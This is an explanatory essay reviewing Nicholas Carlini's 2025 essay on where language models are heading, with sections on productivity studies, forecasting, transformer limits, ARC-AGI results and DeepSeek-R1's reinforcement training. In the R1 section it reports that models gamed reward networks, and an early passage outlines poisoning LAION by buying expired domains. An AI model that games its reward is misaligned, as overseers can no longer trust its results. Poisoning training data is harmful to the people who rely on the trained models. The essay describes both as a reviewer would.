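# Nicholas Carlini's 2025 essay "My Thoughts on the Future of 'AI'"

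## How Carlini came to change position, 2018 to March 2025

On 13 March 2025 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, an essay about where large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are heading. Carlini argues that nobody should feel sure of the answer, because two very different outcomes are both possible. Within three to five years, language models might outperform human experts at most, perhaps all, economically useful thinking. Or in five years they might be much cheaper but only somewhat more capable, with no change that "upends the world order". Carlini thinks neither extreme is likely and expects something in between, but argues that it would be a mistake to rule out either one. Carlini describes giving real probability to both as having "wide error bars".

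This stance puts Carlini at odds with two groups. San Francisco researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) see Carlini as a naysayer, while ordinary programmers think Carlini is crazy for believing that models may soon program better than they do. The essay contains little technical argument, because Carlini suspects that most people pick a conclusion first and look for evidence afterwards. Carlini offers intuitions instead, beginning with an admission of having been wrong about language models for years.

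The March essay is part 2.75 of a series on language models that Carlini planned in three parts and then subdivided. Part 1 described Carlini's own use of the models. In part 2 Carlini invited readers to make forecasts, and in part 2.5 reviewed the forecasts. Carlini left the dangers of the technology for part 3.

Carlini breaks machine-learning systems for a living. According to Carlini's *Career Update* (2025), Carlini finished a doctorate and in 2018 joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, which later merged into Google DeepMind. Carlini's 2023 conference talk, *Computer security in the age of large language models*, covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misreads them, and poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. LAION, a collection of five billion captioned images, is too large to hand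 around, so its makers distribute a list of web addresses. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and choose which picture the next person downloads. Carlini bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION.

The talk also includes a plain explanation of large language models (LLMs). Developers collect all the text they can and train a neural network to predict the next word. Given "Hello, my name is", the network predicts "Nicholas". That word is added to the input, and the process repeats until the network predicts that the text should end. Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

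### The belief that language models were toys

Looking back at talks from roughly 2018 to 2021, Carlini found a consistent view that language models were "fun toys" without practical use. They might be useful for a single task, such as translating text or judging whether a review was favourable, but Carlini never studied them as a general-purpose technology. This view rested on a prediction that a network trained only to guess the next token would lose coherence after a few paragraphs. Carlini thought such a network would never build an internal model of the world described in the text, and so would never become more than a simple statistical predictor.

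Carlini now calls OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Google's PaLM groundbreaking, but still held this belief after all three had appeared. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and could explain jokes. Carlini found this cute and wanted to hear about it again when the model did something useful. PaLM appeared in 2022, so Carlini remained dismissive for some time after expressing this view in talks. The mistake is instructive because Carlini worked at Google and studied such systems for a living.

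By Carlini's 2023 talk at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), the tone had changed. One slide on the abilities of language models reads "They're only going to get better". Carlini told the audience that LLMs have good intuition and can sometimes take a hard task 90% of the way, and that this is enough in many parts of computer security. The examples were writing code, working out what a compiled program does, finding bugs, and writing phishing messages. Carlini said OpenAI's GPT-4 could already code well enough to break published defences against adversarial examples, which is Carlini's own specialty. Carlini also predicted, on another slide, that people who decline to use LLMs will come to sound like people who distrust computers and prefer pencil and paper.

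Near the end, Carlini admitted having thought, five years earlier, that this research would improve safety "in some distant future". That remark is about when the safety of machine learning would start to matter, and is less direct evidence of how capable Carlini had expected language models to become. Still, the slides show that the change of mind was well under way more than a year before Carlini announced it in the essay.

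### What the models did for Carlini's own work

Carlini changed position because the models became useful at work, not because of a theoretical argument. *How I Use "AI"* (Carlini, 2024), a post dated 1 August 2024, describes these uses through 50 conversations with various models, which Carlini estimates are under 2% of the times they had helped. Carlini sorts the uses into "helping me learn" and "automating boring tasks". Carlini declines to make any argument about the future, and considers only whether the models of that day were useful to one programmer, a self-described sceptic who had stayed out of the blockchain boom and whose job was to show how AI models fail.

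The longest example is a web quiz from 2023, in which players guess how likely GPT-4 is to answer a given question correctly. Carlini described the desired pages, GPT-4 wrote almost all of the first version, and they then worked on features in a conversation that reached 30,000 words. The quiz later received more than ten million page views. Models also converted dozens of programs to C or Rust, which made them run 10 to 100 times faster, and wrote the first experiment code for nearly every research paper Carlini had produced in the preceding year. A conversation as long as the one about the quiz also refutes the old prediction about a few paragraphs, though it is weaker evidence on whether the model has any inner picture of the world.

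Carlini estimates that, overall, the models made coding "at least 50% faster". His estimate isn't based on a comparison with the same work done without a model, and people are poor at such estimates. The best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a randomised experiment between February and June 2025, it let experienced open-source developers use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and METR (2026) puts the average gap between their belief and the measurement at 40 percentage points. Coding 50% faster means spending a third less time on the same work, so an error of that size would more than cancel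 Carlini's gain.

The slowdown METR found may not apply to Carlini. METR's developers were working on projects they already knew well, whereas many of Carlini's examples involve unfamiliar tools or throwaway scripts, where a model can help more. Later estimates are also more favorable to AI. From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first round. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits saved 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Carlini's time saving of a third is within the returning developers' range but outside the new recruits'. The new recruits also worked on smaller and younger projects, which fits poorly with the idea that familiarity explains the earlier slowdown.

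METR has little confidence in these newer numbers. Developers had become reluctant to join a study that paid a third of the earlier rate and made them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Since the missing tasks are the ones where AI would save the most time, the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one, though nobody knows by how much.

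The newest randomised result avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models of the same year, but the pilot did not compare either with working alone, the comparison Carlini was making.

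Self-reported speedups, meanwhile, have kept rising. The median respondent among 349 technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the gap may come from jobs that people take on only because AI has made them easy. Some of Carlini's side projects look like that, and "faster" has no clear meaning for work that might never have been started without the model. The wider literature shows a similar pattern. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity across the studies they reviewed. They found that positive results came mostly from developers' perceptions, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave neutral or negative results considerably more often.

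Carlini's phrase "helping me learn" also calls for care, because getting a program to work in an unfamiliar framework is weak evidence of having learned the framework. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, which resembles Carlini's way of working, while the others had a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets. The agent's users finished sooner and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted. Balepur and colleagues point out, however, that understanding one's own program is not the same as acquiring a skill. Carlini also had years of expertise that the students lacked.

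So the 50% figure deserves little weight, but Carlini's change of mind does not depend on it. He had claimed that language models had no practical use, and a working application with ten million page views refutes that whether or not the models saved any time.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

The GPT-4 quiz was meant both to show what the model could build and to test players' predictions. Players moved a slider to state a probability, and the program scored them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they had given to what happened. Lower scores are better. A player who says 90% scores 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. Saying 50% scores 0.69 either way, so a confident answer improves the score a little when it is right and worsens it much more when it is wrong.

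In November 2024 Carlini applied the same idea to the future of the field in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Carlini complains that people hold very confident opinions about AI and would have been just as confident, and completely wrong, five years before. Their claims also tend to be too vague for any event to refute, such as "AIs can never reason". By contrast, a single match could refute the claim that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. Carlini therefore wrote about 30 questions with definite answers, looking ahead to 2027 and 2030. Readers answer half of them with the probability that something will happen, and the other half with a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Anyone who left an address would receive a reminder of their forecasts each January from 2026 to 2030.

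Carlini wanted the forecasts to be calibrated, so that nine in ten of a person's 90% intervals would contain the true answer. He discussed other people's predictions in part 2.5 of the series, before the March essay. Signs of poor calibration can appear before the answers are known. For example, if no single number fell inside more than half of the respondents' ranges on a question about programming contests, at most half of them could be right, even though all had claimed 90% confidence.

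That would look damning, but on one question it would prove rather little. A calibrated forecaster still misses one time in ten, and because everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome, one surprising development can make hundreds of careful people miss at once. Repeated misses would be harder to explain this way. Someone who answers all of the roughly 15 range questions should expect one or two misses, and if the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss five or more only about once in eighty tries. But the questions are not independent, because if AI in general moves faster than people expect, many ranges will fail in the same direction. This weakens the test, but a pattern across many questions would still be real evidence of overconfidence, while a single split vote would be only a hint of it.

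Carlini's remedy is to widen the intervals. Whether that is good advice depends on how one scores them, since a range wide enough to include everything is never wrong and never informative. Statisticians use the interval score to balance the two. For a 90% interval it is

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the answer falls outside it

and lower is better. Suppose a question's answer must lie between 0 and 100, and it turns out to be 99. The range from 0 to 100 contains the answer and scores 100, all of it for width. The range from 40 to 60 is only 20 wide but misses by 39, so it scores 20 + 780 = 800. A forecaster who said 90 to 100 scores 10. Width beats false precision by a long way here, and knowledge beats both.

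The factor of 20 rewards forecasters for giving an honest 90% interval. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but it also removes 20 points if the answer lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of that is greater than one in twenty. The same reasoning applies to the bottom end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, which makes it a 90% interval. If a forecaster's range really leaves a 20% chance above it, each extra point of width adds one point to the penalty and removes four on average, so Carlini's advice is sound. The same advice makes forecasts worse for someone who is already calibrated.

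The direction of the old errors also matters. In the example, moving the range from 40 to 60 up to 80 to 100 would have scored 20, far better than widening it to cover the whole scale. By the essay's own account, Carlini always erred by expecting too little of language models, which is a reason to move the centre of the forecast upwards as well as to widen it. Carlini seems to have done both, since the possibility that models overtake human experts went from something not worth considering to one end of the range. But "have wider error bars" describes only the widening, and a reader who had been expecting too much would need to move the centre down.

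### From DeepMind to Anthropic

On 5 March 2025, eight days before the essay, Carlini announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Carlini left because of a disagreement over publication. Carlini believes that research on the security flaws of machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write it up for other scientists, without public-relations polish or legal hedging. DeepMind's leadership did not share those beliefs, and getting approval for papers had grown steadily harder. Carlini exempted immediate colleagues and managers from the criticism and kept the particulars private, so the public record contains only Carlini's incomplete account of the dispute.

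Carlini had also considered founding a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because someone inside a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. It was also the easiest choice to undo, since leaving after two months would hurt nobody else, while a nonprofit would have needed two or three years of commitment. He planned to stay for one year and then reconsider, because the future was changing too fast for him to commit to more. His wide error bars about the future thus shaped the decision by giving him good reason to prefer a choice he could reverse.

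At the time of the post, Carlini did not believe that "full artificial general intelligence", meaning AI as capable as people across the board, would arrive in the next two to three years, but had large error bars and would reconsider everything if it looked possible a year later. In the essay the following week, Carlini instead emphasized that such an AI was "possible" within three years. The two statements are compatible, since Carlini did not expect such an AI that soon but did not rule it out.

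In the essay, Carlini disclosed a job at Anthropic starting the following week, which created a financial interest in language models looking important. The disclosure comes in the middle of the case for a plateau, just after Carlini speculates that Anthropic might be holding back its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, because it was "just not that impressive". Carlini adds that this speculation rests on no inside information. Someone trying to flatter a new employer would be unlikely to choose that example. The financial interest is still a reason to check the essay's more optimistic passages against public evidence, and Carlini wrote in the career post that one should never trust a company completely, including Anthropic.

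## The argument that language models have no known fixed limit

Many people expect language models to stall because they think the method has a built-in limit. Carlini, who used to agree, explains their view with an analogy to reaching the Moon. Builders can get closer by putting up taller towers, but no tower will ever reach it. On this view, language models are like a hot-air balloon, which goes far higher than any tower but will never get there either, so eventually someone has to invent the rocket.

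Carlini replies that physics explains why towers and balloons fall short, but no known law sets a limit for language models. Sceptics instead name specific things that they say models will never do, and models keep doing them. Six months before the essay, people were saying that nothing would improve on GPT-4. Models that reason at length before they answer then came out, and some sceptics named harder things. Carlini accepts that they may be right this time, but asks them to choose one thing in advance and to admit they were wrong if a model does it.

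The record of crossed lines is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a particular line, which is all Carlini needs to show. But a limit could still exist without a known law behind it, just as a balloon could not have reached the Moon even before anyone knew that air thins with height. The crossed lines are also a poor guide to distant obstacles, because people tend to draw lines just beyond what current models can do. Carlini suggests four lines that a sceptic might choose, and in March 2025 he considered three of them partly crossed already.

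### Learning from few examples

Carlini offers ARC-AGI as a counterexample to the sceptical claim that language models cannot generalise from a small amount of data, and so could never learn a board game from its rules or a programming language from its manual. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use.

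OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on these puzzles in 2024. That December, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. People would solve them for about $5 each. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so it had already been exposed to the format, though not to the rules in the test. Carlini's verdict that the line was "already partly wrong" was about right.

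Since then, models have nearly solved the original test and two harder successors. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on the original, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, which is harder than learning a board game from a rulebook. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

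These games are short and fully predictable, so the results may not carry over to learning over many hours. In August 2026, before Astra's release, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, reviewed attempts at the video game Slay the Spire. Agents with a setup built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, well below a top player with fifty hours of practice. A sceptic could still argue that language models have a fixed limit in this kind of learning, but that limit would be much narrower than the one Carlini described.

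### Exceeding the training data

Another possible limit is that a model can never produce anything better than the best example in its training data. Carlini points to research on chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on records of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, without being given the board or the rules. Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on.

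The improvement depends on how the model picks its moves. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among six bad moves, so each bad move comes up 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and draws from them will play the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always picks the likeliest move, it will play the best one every time. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks its top choice. This works like a majority vote among the players, which cancels mistakes that differ from player to player. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting a model cannot beat the best player it learned from without lowering the temperature.

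A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves from games rated up to 1500, which may be why the model trained on them gained nothing. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Carlini slightly overstates the result. He wrote that the models played better than any game they had trained on, but the study compared them with players' ratings, and a weak player sometimes plays an excellent game.

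Better evidence against this line has come from models that do more than imitate. Developers now train them on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so the quality of human examples no longer limits how well the models can perform. Models could not have copied the 2026 mathematical proofs discussed below from their training data, because nobody had written them before.

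### Finite computation

The third line concerns multi-step reasoning. A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens, but only in a single parallel step. A longer question therefore gives the network more input to process but no more sequential steps to process it in.

A person can follow a ball under one of five cups through a written list of 10,000 shuffles by noting its position after each one, even though each shuffle may rearrange all five cups. A network with 100 layers that must answer at once has only 100 rounds to process the whole list. Some problems have shortcuts that work in a fixed number of rounds however long the input is, but most complexity theorists believe this one does not.

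Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. They then ask what changes if the model writes intermediate tokens first. If f is the function that takes a text and returns the next token, then

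fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where the dot means "followed by" and fᵏ(x) is the original text x with k new tokens added. Each new token sends the longer text through all the layers again. In the cup example, the model can write down the ball's position after each shuffle, so that each pass has only one shuffle to apply. How much this helps depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with n, the length of the input:

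| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which leaves out the cup problem |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | The cup problem, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can track |
| About n² | The route problem as well |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

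The entries about what transformers cannot do rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. The positive results assume an idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably require too much computation in practice. The mathematics does refute the claim that transformers can never reason beyond a fixed number of steps, but the evidence that training can find weights that use the extra steps well comes from the success of reasoning models.

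Carlini admits that a model can still handle only a few hundred thousand tokens at once, but calls this "basically irrelevant in practice", since ordinary computers have finite memory too. He dismissed the limit too quickly, because memory matters a good deal in practice, although better engineering has gone a long way towards easing the problem. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had already found that the same two changes helped the earlier GPT-5.6, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

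### New knowledge

Carlini calls the production of new knowledge "maybe the last barrier" that models might fail to cross. It is also the hardest to define, because most new work applies old ideas to different problems. Some of Carlini's own research, for example, came from applying codebreaking methods to language models.

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because nobody knew how to solve them. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central problems in the field, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, according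 to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed the argument.

These results refute the line as Carlini worded it, that models would only ever do "things we know how to do today". They don't settle how original the ideas are. One mathematician told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the unit-distance proof used ideas very similar to published work that it did not credit. That is a serious complaint about scholarship but a weak objection to novelty, because human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October with "clever new ideas", though he knows of no direct practical use for the results yet.

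The models still fail far more often than they succeed on such problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results came from about 4,000 open problems, and that 63% of those results are full solutions. Even a low success rate refutes the claim that models can never solve such problems. A stronger objection is that people chose the problems, and that mathematical results can be checked unusually firmly. The proofs therefore don't show whether models can choose good questions, or make discoveries that only a slow experiment can confirm.

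### The other complaints

Carlini also answers several complaints that he used to make himself. One is that models make silly mistakes, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". He replies that people should not judge a tool by its worst use, just as they don't complain that a calculator makes a terrible hammer. This reply works for a tool that people use only when it suits the job, but less well for a system that might replace experts at most of their tasks, because an employer cannot set aside the tasks that the system does badly.

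Carlini responds to the complaint that models do not really understand anything by saying that nobody asks whether Stockfish understands chess, only whether it wins. But Stockfish only plays chess. People who ask whether a language model understands a subject often want to know whether its good performance will carry over to unfamiliar cases, which is a practical question. The reader's understanding matters too. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an AI proof whose central idea is buried deep in the paper, and remarks that the Lean check "doesn't give me any understanding". A proof that is hard to understand is less useful to a mathematician who hopes to build on it, and usefulness is the standard Carlini proposes.

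Carlini concedes that models need far more data than people do, but doubts that data will run out within the few years his essay covers. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde considers learning from less data the most important problem in AI. Data is already short for much valuable work, because that work depends on knowledge few people have written down. Models compare better with people once their general training is finished. Anthropic's Fable completed the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and Planned Obsolescence estimates that it used much less computation than a ten-year-old's brain would. That estimate excludes both the model's training and the child's first ten years.

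Carlini prefers not to discuss whether models are "human level", because ability has too many dimensions for a single comparison. That is reasonable, but he also predicts that models may surpass human experts at most economically useful tasks, and testing that prediction will require comparing models with experts task by task.

On made-up answers, Carlini argues that people already cope with errors on the internet, and that programmers can test code by running it. Checking has helped in mathematics, where one successful OpenAI prompt had the model divide its work among up to 64 agents. Scientific American reports that such teamwork is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. Work that takes as long to check as to do remains a problem. Carlini also fears that models will err so rarely that companies trust them with important decisions, until one mistake causes a disaster.

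### The 70% bet

Carlini also offered sceptics a bet. Anyone who could list problems that people find trivial but that no model would solve in the near future could write a paper about them with him, and after a year or two they would see who was right. He gave the models a 70% chance of winning. No such paper seems to have appeared, but ARC Prize has run a similar experiment.

ARC Prize announced the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark on 24 March 2025, eleven days after the essay, with puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. At the end of that year, the best entry in its competition scored 24% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The commercial model Fable 5 had already scored 89.2% in June 2026, fifteen months after the announcement.

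Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and two months later The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that leading models scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6, which had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". By early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

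Carlini would have won both of these bets, though neither quite matches his terms. ARC Prize never claimed that models could not solve its puzzles, and a prize encourages people to work on the tasks it covers. Everyday errands attract less of that effort. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. By August it was unclear whether any system could, and none was close to being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, even though several had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A sceptic who had bet against AI on party planning would have done better than one who had bet against it on puzzles. But it would have been hard to agree on what counted as success, and Carlini's two years do not end until March 2027.

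### The burden of proof

Carlini then argues against himself. The burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a machine can do anything a person can do, only better. Almost everyone agrees that language models had a long way to go in 2025, so many obstacles probably lay ahead, and the ones already overcome may have been the smallest. Data, computing power or money could run out. Reinforcement learning might be a trick that works once, or each new trick might be harder to find than the last.

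Yet Carlini is unsure that the burden of proof falls only on the optimists. If a trend has held while developers scaled up their models by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, perhaps the person who expects it to break within the next three should explain why. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the trend continues, using only its past successes. After six successes in a row, the chance that the next three attempts all succeed is (6 + 1) / (6 + 3 + 1), or 70%. Orders of magnitude are not independent trials, and each costs about ten times as much as the one before, so the true figure could be quite different. But a record like this does not justify certainty on either side, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims to be sure.

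Surprisingly, Carlini still believes that something fundamental will stop language models from growing exponentially in capability, though he concedes that he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. His only argument is that anyone who scales a technology up by many orders of magnitude will probably meet problems they did not foresee. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage on his blog six days after the essay appeared. Published replies to the essay are scarce, and Willison's recommends it more than it critiques it. He calls the arguments on both sides compelling and disputes none of them.

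Carlini asks other sceptics to name the limit they believe in, but he cannot name his own, so no result could prove him wrong. His belief in a limit is also the kind of hunch that misled him before, when he expected too little of language models for years. His argument from experience has some force, because exponential growth in the physical world always ends, but it doesn't show when. Growth could stop next year, or long after models have overtaken every human expert, and his belief would be correct in both cases. It is therefore a poor reason to favour the plateau over the more dramatic outcome.

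## The two futures and the signs that would tell them apart

If no known law limits language models, their future depends on what drives their progress. Carlini describes two possible futures. In one, models help people build better models, so each advance speeds up the next. In the other, progress comes from spending more and more money on training, and ends when investors stop paying.

### Technology that improves itself

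The case for growth starts with computer chips. Engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help them design the next ones. Nobody in the 1970s could have gone straight to today's 3-nanometre manufacturing, because it depended on 5-nanometre manufacturing and everything before it. Precision machinery developed in the same way. A machine accurate to one centimetre cannot make the parts for a machine accurate to one nanometre, but it can make parts for a slightly more accurate machine, which can then do the same.

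Language models could follow this pattern by writing the code and doing the research behind their successors. In March 2025, Carlini saw this beginning on a small scale. The coding tool Aider had written most of its own code, and a DeepSeek model was writing low-level routines to make DeepSeek's models run faster. He still thought that very fast progress by this route was "somewhat unlikely". Models could also help by improving the data used to train the next models, which doesn't require the ability to do research. Carlini suspected that this was already happening, and his example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

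DeepSeek describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a model that had only learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers. A program marked them by fixed rules, comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution or running computer code against test cases. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

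advantage = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly. The adjusted model then answers new questions, and the process repeats.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems the model solves some of the time, so the model needs harder problems as it improves.

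DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, producing about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had shown it how to reason.

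These results come from R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Carlini's brief account of the training fits R1-Zero better than R1. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and several more stages of training. In one stage, an intermediate model wrote many candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best as training data. Together with other material, these answers made up about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

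The method suits tasks with checkable answers because a model in training will learn anything that raises its reward. A rule that compares two numbers is hard to exploit, but nobody can write a rule like that for judging essays. Developers usually substitute a second neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and the model can learn to write text that this network overrates. DeepSeek kept such networks out of its reasoning training. In R1's last stage, it used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to this kind of cheating. Checking must also be quick, and DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

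Carlini sees little fundamental difference between R1 and AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. The rewards work similarly, but R1 needed a stock of problems with known answers, while AlphaZero never ran out of suitably hard games because its opponent improved whenever it did. DeepSeek also concluded that the original model already had much of the potential for reasoning, and that the training unlocked it. Some of the leap may therefore have been a one-time gain.

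Even real self-improvement can plateau. Suppose one round adds 10 points to a model's ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 20 points. Ability grows without limit only if the gains do not shrink too fast, and neither R1 nor the history of chips shows how quickly they will shrink for language models.

### Progress that depends on money

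Carlini's example of a plateau is NASA, which received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in the next three years and another fourfold in the four after that, to about 4%. NASA sent a person into space in 1961 and landed people on the Moon in 1969. Someone in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a Moon base and people on Mars. But NASA's share halved within five years of reaching 4% and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

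Carlini writes that the last Moon walk was closer to the end of the First World War than to the present, to show how long ago it was. This is slightly wrong, though the error does not affect his argument. The walk came 54 years after the war ended and 52 years before the essay, so the comparison will not be true until January 2027.

Carlini dates the peak of NASA's share to around 1965, four years before the first moon landing, so NASA's greatest achievements came after its funding had started to fall. If language models followed the same course, impressive new models could keep appearing for years after investors had begun to withdraw, a possibility he does not mention.

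Spending on AI has grown faster than NASA's share did between 1958 and 1965, when it rose about 1.7-fold a year. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, about a fourfold increase each year. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) cites an estimate that training costs are now rising fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, OpenAI's costs would pass $1 trillion within three years.

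Carlini's main evidence that larger training runs were becoming less effective was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. He writes that it did only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, the version of GPT-4 then in general use. The table also includes DeepSeek's scores for R1, released a month before GPT-4.5.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
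|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 49.2% |

"Slightly better" fairly describes the programming result but not the other two. Carlini's disappointment makes more sense when GPT-4.5 is compared with R1. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, yet it only matched R1 in science and scored far lower in mathematics. That is evidence against relying on size alone, but it also shows that developers had already found another way to make progress.

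The comparison with NASA is weakest on income. As Carlini says, landing people on the Moon earns no money directly, so the programme depended on taxpayers' patience. AI companies have paying customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in late 2025, according to AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its own had passed $30 billion. But these figures don't subtract the companies' costs, and training is only one of the large ones. The companies still need investors who expect the next model to earn more than the last.

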